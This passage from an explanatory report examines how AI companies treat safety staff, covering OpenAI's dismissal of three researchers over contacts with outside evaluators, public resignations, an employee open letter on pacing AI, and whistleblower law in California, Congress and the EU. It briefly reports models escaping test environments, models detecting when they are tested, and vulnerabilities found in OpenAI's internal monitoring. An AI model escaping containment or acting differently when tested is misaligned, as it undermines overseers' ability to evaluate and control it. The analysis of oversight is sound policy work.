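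| Balesni | Commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning readable | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He shared no company secrets, removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | Co-leader of the programme for safety cases | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported the mistake within minutes |

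Korbak and colleagues wrote in their letter that they had followed the norms of the time, and that internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation were "being developed in real time". They denied leaking a story to The Information, a technology news site, about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They said the story had undermined their own efforts to limit such designs. They had also heard rumours of an allegation about a board-level memo, which they said OpenAI had never put to them.

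OpenAI replied on 9 October that a "thorough investigation" had found breaches of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It added that its work required a high degree of trust. In a statement quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it said each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the breaches went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations.

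Nobody disputes that Korbak dealt with METR as part of his job or that Wang opened a message meant for an executive. OpenAI has not publicly described what information anyone mishandled. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) writes that Bloomberg reported some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

### Why contact with evaluators was at issue

An outside evaluator investigating an incident has to know how the company trained the models, what its monitoring covered and which warnings staff missed, and much of that is secret. Nolan reports that METR and Redwood Research had six days inside OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. With so little time, they must have depended heavily on an insider to tell them which records to open. That person has to decide, many times a day, whether a detail is necessary background or a trade secret.

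Balesni's work carried a similar risk, since companies cannot agree to avoid a dangerous design without saying something about what they are building. Wang's case, as she describes it, did not involve evaluators. It raises a different problem, because an employee who loses her job after reporting her own mistake is an example that discourages others from reporting theirs. OpenAI's wider claim of repeated breaches may concern other conduct, but Wang says the email was the reason she was given.

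Koch and co-authors, who help whistleblowers or have worked inside an AI company, see a contradiction in OpenAI promising evaluators more information and then firing people who allegedly gave them some. They wrote before the later reports appeared. The contradiction is weaker than they suggest, because a company can approve some disclosures and forbid others. But OpenAI had made its promise less than three weeks earlier, and staff needed to know which disclosures were allowed.

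### What came out later

On 22 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, according to the summary in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved channel but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. This is the most specific evidence so far for the company's account, but it concerns how some of the researchers communicated and does not show that they gave away a secret.

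Representative Greg Casar said the dismissals looked like the firing of whistleblowers and promised to demand transparency from OpenAI. By early October, California's attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission were also investigating the company, but over security incidents and safety practices. Charlie Bullock of the policy institute LawAI wrote that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety groups, and that there probably should not be one.

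Korbak and colleagues had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. It did not, and METR joined the embedded assessment programme in November. The dismissed employees had also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups. The programme partly answers this request by limiting how Apollo may use employees' remarks, but employees also need to know which remarks could get them fired.

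### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson left OpenAI in the same week that the three dismissals became public. He had worked there for three and a half years and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also says he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that the problem was the company's culture, not a missing rule.

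Robinson wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*), but he thought this method no longer suited models that could escape from a test environment. In his view, his former colleagues were clever and tried to make good choices, but the company hurried from launch to launch without enough care. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations, where slow planning and several layers of backup stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He told NPR's Scott Simon that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

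OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That same week it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed its safety tests, which is some evidence for that claim.

Robinson's account describes decoupling from the inside, though he has a reason to defend a text he helped write. The framework has gaps, and requiring the chief executive to explain why he overruled the Safety Advisory Group could change behaviour even in a hurried company. Nuclear safety also depends on more than culture, because American power stations need a licence to operate and have government inspectors permanently on site. Still, Robinson's main point fits the surgical residents' experience, since nearly identical programmes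 had different results at Advent and Bayshore.

### What a dismissal does to those who remain

Colleagues learn from a dismissal what could get them dismissed too. If the employer explains exactly what the person did, colleagues can avoid doing the same. If it gives only a general reason, such as mishandling information, cautious colleagues will avoid anything that resembles the dismissed person's work. A dismissal without a clear explanation can therefore silence people who have done nothing wrong, and Detert and Edmondson's research on silence suggests that employees can retain such lessons after the manager responsible has left.

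A dismissal also breaks working relationships, which does the same damage as the reorganisations that Ali and colleagues described. METR lost its technical contact at OpenAI, and anyone who took over the role knew what had happened to the last person in it, which served as a warning.

The evidence for a chilling effect at OpenAI is mostly indirect. Korbak and colleagues say that their former colleagues became afraid to speak, but they had already been dismissed and could not see this for themselves. They also write that staff could disagree openly and draw on outside experts until the week of the dismissals, whereas Kokotajlo had described safety staff losing ground two years earlier. Both may be right about different teams. Counts of the concerns staff raised and of their contacts with evaluators, before and after October, would be better evidence than either account.

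Dismissals can also provoke people to speak out. Over 2,000 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru, which probably helped bring about Pichai's apology. Gebru did not get her job back, and the company fired Mitchell two months later. Public anger can make a dismissal more damaging to the company, but it mostly comes too late to help the person dismissed. It may make executives who remember it less likely to dismiss someone else.

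### How unclear rules give the employer discretion

Suppose an employee who liaises with evaluators sends them 200 messages during an investigation. The rules are vague enough that each message has a 0.5 per cent chance of later looking like a breach to a strict reader. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one message looks like a breach is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). Most people who did this job well would therefore give their employer grounds for dismissal, which the employer could choose whether to use. Sending only 50 messages would cut the employee's risk to about 22 per cent, but the evaluators would get a quarter of the help.

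This discretion matters most for the people who enforce a company's other rules. A researcher who tells an executive that a model has crossed a threshold is in a weaker position if the executive's security staff could find a fault in her messages. This is true even if nobody threatens her, because she knows that the company applies its strict rule on sensitive information loosely and could enforce it more strictly at any time.

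In the October dispute, OpenAI also cited the written policy while the safety researchers appealed to how people had actually worked, a reversal of the usual roles of reformer and defender. From the company's point of view, it was closing a gap between policy and practice. But Korbak and colleagues say they learned of the stricter reading of the policy when they lost their jobs, whereas surgical residents at Advent and Bayshore learned of the new system before they were expected to follow it.

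Comparing how a company treats similar breaches would help distinguish enforcement from retaliation. OpenAI's explanation would be more convincing if it had also dismissed recruiters or engineers who used disappearing messages with outsiders, and the researchers' explanation would be more convincing if it had tolerated the practice. Le Roux's remark about Google's paper reviews is evidence of this kind, though it comes from one researcher. Only OpenAI has the records to make this comparison for its own staff.

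### The company's case for confidentiality

Safety work produces some of the most dangerous information an AI company holds. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected live systems, though METR had not checked this. A list of such weaknesses would help a spy or a criminal as much as it helps an auditor. Details of infrastructure or model design are also valuable to competitors.

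A company cannot easily make an exception for employees with good motives, because it cannot verify motives and anyone could claim to be acting for safety. An employee may also misjudge what is harmless, since a detail that means little to her could be revealing to someone who already knows the rest. Executives and directors need some privacy too, because they are less likely to discuss a risk frankly if they expect to read about it in the press. OpenAI may also have legal reasons not to publish details about former employees, so its reluctance to give details does not prove that it has none.

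It is hard to defend safety staff using disappearing messages, even if they chose them only for privacy, because neither managers nor the board can later check what an employee told an evaluator. Safety staff want chief executives to record their reasons for overruling advice, and they should likewise keep records of their own contacts with outsiders.

A company can do all this with a specific rule. It could list the topics that staff may discuss with each evaluator, provide one logged channel, and name a person to rule on doubtful cases. It could warn, rather than dismiss, an employee who promptly reports a first mistake. If clearing each answer took a day, a six-day investigation would allow about six rounds of questions, so the company would have to answer within hours.

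Even a clear rule leaves room for retaliation if the person who decides whether a breach deserves dismissal is an executive whose releases the employee checks. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could review any proposed dismissal of safety staff before it takes effect and see the evidence in confidence. The company would not have to publish its secrets, and people who do not run the launches would hear the employee's case.

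## Petitions, open letters and whistleblower protection in AI companies

Employees who doubt that their company will hear them fairly can act with colleagues or take their concerns outside the company. Staff at AI companies have tried both since 2024.

### The 2024 letter

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned unless he signed a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. He refused, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns. Whistleblower law gave them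 little protection because it mostly covers people who report illegal acts, and the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

OpenAI has since published a policy against retaliation, and California has banned contracts that stop certain AI staff from reporting serious dangers to the authorities. The letter may have helped bring about these changes, but other campaigners wanted them too. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the first serious federal bill on the subject in May 2025, but it had not become law by August 2026.

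### What the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

Two years later, a much larger group of AI staff signed a letter with their employers' approval. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signatures and later reached 1,171. The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They added that society might then need to buy time, but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and regulatory tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

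The statement does not list any such tools. One example might be a way for companies to check that a rival had cut back a training run.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it with two of his co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan, also signed. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, signed in the same month he put the company's safety teams under its research organisation.

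Some news outlets made the request sound stronger than it was. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story carried by ABC7 Los Angeles, reported that staff were urging the government to slow AI development, although the signatories had asked only for the means to do so later. Some signatories did want more. An Anthropic safety researcher, in a post archived by The Code, wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down" and that this was the letter's intent. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented beside his signature that companies must coordinate to slow the race. The letter had to ask for less than Gao wanted for his company's leaders to be able to sign it too.

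### Objections to the letter

John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at Thinking Machines, signed the letter but added that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. His comment points to a weakness in the letter, which contains no demands on the companies whose leaders signed it. Amodei could slow Anthropic down without the government's permission. He would probably reply with the argument in Anthropic's safety policy, that a careful company that pauses alone lets a less careful one take the lead.

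A sceptic could also object that if every developer has to slow down together, the leading companies keep their lead and newcomers find it harder to catch up. This does not prove bad faith, since someone who sincerely feared a race would ask for the same thing, but it is a reason to look closely at who would run the system. The effort might also fail if China refused to take part, which is presumably why the signatories wanted it to be international.

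### Pressure on leaders or on rivals

A petition puts pressure on leaders when it asks them for something they would prefer not to give. The 13 signatories of 2024 did this when they asked their own employers to drop contract terms that kept former staff quiet. So did the Google employees who protested at Timnit Gebru's departure. *Pacing the Frontier* instead asks the government to act, and its demand would also bind rivals, which is what a leader who feels trapped in a race needs. If one of two level companies pauses for three months and the other does not, it ends up three months behind, but if both pause, neither loses ground. A chief executive who would like to pause therefore gains from a petition that makes joint pauses possible, while one who has no intention of pausing can sign without giving anything up.

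The company's endorsement also makes it impossible to tell from the total how many of the 1,171 signatories would have signed against their leaders' wishes, because an employee takes little risk in signing a letter that her chief executive has signed. Much of the signing was what Burris calls supportive voice, which managers tend to reward.

Even so, the letter may give staff some leverage later. Leaders who have said publicly that the world may need to slow down will find it harder to call an employee alarmist for proposing it. A researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI can now quote her own chief scientist, much as a press operator can quote the 90-degree rule. But the letter sets no threshold or deadline, so an executive can always reply that the time has not come. A harder test would be a petition asking one company to delay a particular model, with named dates and safeguards.

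### Coxon's resignation

Six weeks after the letter appeared, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and published his reasons in seven posts on X. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote on 8 September that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He argued that Anthropic's people understood the stakes but believed no one else would act responsibly, and so felt they had to reach superintelligence first. According to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*, he thought the answer might eventually include a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that he also called on other staff to rethink their work.

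In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that a company under pressure to race would start skipping steps in its oversight. He also said models now routinely detect when someone is testing them, which makes the tests less informative.

He left after four months, two months before his first Anthropic shares were due to vest. This made it harder to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise the company's value before it went public. He still held OpenAI shares, so he was criticising a company he partly owned.

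By 13 September Coxon's first post had about 169 million views, compared with about 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) attributes the difference to colleagues' replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and Pachocki called for "extreme caution".

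This explanation is plausible because a claim that current staff confirm under their own names is stronger than one from a single departing employee. But the cases also differed in other ways. Sharma's letter expressed general unease, while Coxon accused two named companies. Models from both had broken out of test environments that summer, so readers had a recent example. The Wall Street Journal also published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his thread, and three AI policy accounts shared it within 15 minutes. Arranging publicity in advance is normal and does not make a warning false, but it helps a post spread.

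Hubinger's 10 per cent is only a personal estimate. A Fortune reporter (2026) complained instead that such warnings leave the public anxious and unsure what to do.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay on pacing in which he promised access for outside evaluators. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. They agreed about the danger but not about what a company should do while it waits for others to act. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, whereas Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban. The promise of access was more than Coxon had obtained as an employee, but he had not asked for it, and Amodei may have planned the essay before Coxon resigned.

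### What followed in Congress

Lawmakers reacted within days. According to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), the response was broader than after earlier warnings from AI staff and included members who seldom take a strong part in AI debates. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican whose committee oversees the Commerce Department, spoke of legislation on "catastrophic risks" that he was writing with Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, also a Republican, called for a special session.

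*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) counted dozens of members who wanted urgent action, most of them Democrats. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan committee on AI. But House Republican leaders gave no sign of urgency, and the House had only four working days left before the November elections. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that extreme predictions usually undermine the credibility of whoever makes them.

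Much of what members promoted that week already existed. Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on his legislation for some time. Representative Ted Lieu already had a "kill switch" bill, and Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting one to pause advanced AI. Coxon's posts brought these proposals more attention, and perhaps more supporters, but did not prompt lawmakers to write them.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill later in September. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee set out her own plan for catastrophic risks, and a House Democrat published a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. By 4 December none of the major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI had become law, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*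 (December 2026). Many Democrats had told Solender in September that they would take up the issue in 2027 if they won a majority, and the party won both houses in November. Coxon's effect may therefore become clearer after January, but it will then be hard to separate from the election's.

### What a person gives up by leaving

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation in decline: leaving it ("exit") and complaining to it ("voice"). A public resignation combines them. It shows outsiders that someone who knew the company well thought the problem was serious enough to give up a job and money over it. It also frees the speaker from managers who could punish her, although any confidentiality agreement still binds her.

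Having left, Coxon can no longer see test results, ask a colleague what went wrong in a training run or object in a meeting before a release. Coxon's knowledge will also soon be out of date, because models change within months. Hubinger stayed, so he can still do these things, and as a current employee he could add weight to Coxon's warning.

Resignations may also deprive the remaining worried staff of allies. Suppose six people on a team of 20 are seriously worried about their company's direction. If three resign and the company replaces them with people who are not worried, the worried share of the team falls from 30 to 15 per cent. Advent's residents needed a group of willing colleagues to make the new rule work, and a safety team that loses its most worried members is less likely to form one.

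Whether resigning does more good than staying depends on the person's job. A pretraining researcher with no part in release decisions loses little influence over safety by leaving, and Coxon's posts probably had more effect than several years in his job would have had. A member of a group that reviews releases loses much more. She might do better to stay until leaders overrule her on a specific decision, because she can then give outsiders a dated example as well as a general fear.

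### What California's law protects

California's SB 53 gives some AI staff legal protection for warnings like those of 2024. Its whistleblower rules apply to every company that has trained a model above the law's computing limit, but only those that also exceed its revenue limit must provide the anonymous reporting channel described below. In January 2026 only OpenAI was publicly known to meet both tests, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The computing limit may leave out some capable models. Kaplan wrote in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. However, a company meets the computing test if it has trained just one model above the limit.

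The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* gives the fullest protection to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include deaths caused by a model that has escaped control, and the theft of model weights that leads to harm. Nobody yet knows whether the definition of a covered employee includes most security engineers or only the few people who assess catastrophic risks. A pretraining researcher like Coxon might well fall outside it. Contractors are not covered, because legislators removed them in late amendments, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. AI companies often use contractors to test models, so the law leaves out some of the people most likely to find a problem.

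A covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger to the public that arises from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also cause the harm in certain ways, such as by helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The threshold is high, and it is hard to estimate how many people a new kind of accident would kill. The OpenAI executive who opposed AI erotica could not have relied on this part of the law, because that product posed no such risk.

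A covered employee may also report that the company has broken SB 53, for example by failing to follow its own published framework. California's general labour law protects other employees who report such breaches, or any other violation of law, to the authorities or to a superior. In every case the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe what she reports, so she keeps her protection even if she is mistaken.

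SB 53 protects covered employees who report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect disclosures to journalists, the public or outside evaluators, so the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October could not have relied on it for their contacts with METR, and it would not have covered Coxon's posts.

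SB 53 requires large developers to provide an internal channel where covered employees can report anonymously, and to update each person who reports every month on the investigation's findings and the actions taken. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its directors and officers, except anyone a report accuses. An employee can use the channel if she acts in good faith, but she can sue over retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief. Someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel correctly and have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and dismissed her.

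An employee who sues must show that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. This helps the employee when the company holds most of the records. The court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's action would discourage other employees from reporting. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

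The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which a company with annual revenue of $500 million earns in about ten minutes. The prospect of a lawsuit is a stronger deterrent. The Institute for Law & AI also doubts that a report will always lead to action, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the reports it has reviewed, which should give the first figures on how often staff use these rights.

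### Federal proposals and European law

Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect staff who report any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without setting a minimum number of deaths. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and extended them to contractors. Sayidali and colleagues think this gives the rules their best chance of becoming law, because Congress has to pass a defence bill every year. The Great American AI Act, a broader bipartisan draft, has its own whistleblower rules.

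A federal law could also weaken California's SB 53, which does not apply where federal law preempts it. A bipartisan House draft published in June would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That risk had receded by December, when Transformer reported that none of the major proposals before Congress would override stronger state laws.

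The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers more people than SB 53, including contractors and relatives who might suffer reprisals. It protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, and the AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the act. Employees can report to their employer or the authorities, and in some circumstances to the public, such as when danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act. Each member state applies the directive through its own law, so it offers little protection to an engineer employed in San Francisco.

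| | California | Federal proposals | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Certain safety staff; all employees for breaches of law | AI employees, and contractors in the defence-bill version | Workers, contractors and relatives |
| What | Catastrophic risks; breaches of law | Any substantial and specific danger; breaches of law | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act |
| Telling the public | Not protected under SB 53 | Aimed at reports to employers and government | Protected in some circumstances |
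| Status | In force since January 2026 | Not enacted as of August 2026 | In force through national laws |

### A broken promise that may not be illegal

Lena, an invented engineer, tests models for hacking ability at a large AI company in California. Her company's policy promises outside specialists ten working days with every new model before release. For the latest model, managers gave them four. The specialists found nothing alarming, and nobody has been harmed. Lena thinks the company broke its promise but did nothing illegal.

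Lena may be wrong about the law. If the company made the promise in the framework it published to comply with SB 53, breaking that promise is a violation, and she can report it to the attorney general or to her manager whether or not she counts as a covered employee. The text of the promise and the dates of the specialists' access would probably give her reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law.

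But OpenAI and Anthropic keep their legal compliance documents separate from their main safety policies. If the ten days appear only in the main policy, the company probably broke no law by cutting them to four. Lena could still report a catastrophic danger if she is a covered employee, but the specialists' clean result leaves her with little evidence of one. Her best remaining ground would be a false statement in the company's published report on the model. If the report claimed that the specialists had their full ten days, the company may have misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

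Grassley's bill would not do much for an employee who reported that a safety test had been cut by six days, because the missing days are not in themselves a substantial and specific danger. In Europe she could argue that the shortened test breached the company's duty under the AI Act to assess serious risks, though a regulator might decide that four days of testing were enough.

If none of this works, she can rely on the company's promise not to retaliate against staff who report breaches of its policies. She could also try issue selling, by asking an executive whether the company meant to shorten the test. She has little time for either route. Even under SB 53, directors need to see internal reports only once a quarter, so if the model is due out in two weeks, they may not read about the missing days until customers are already using it.
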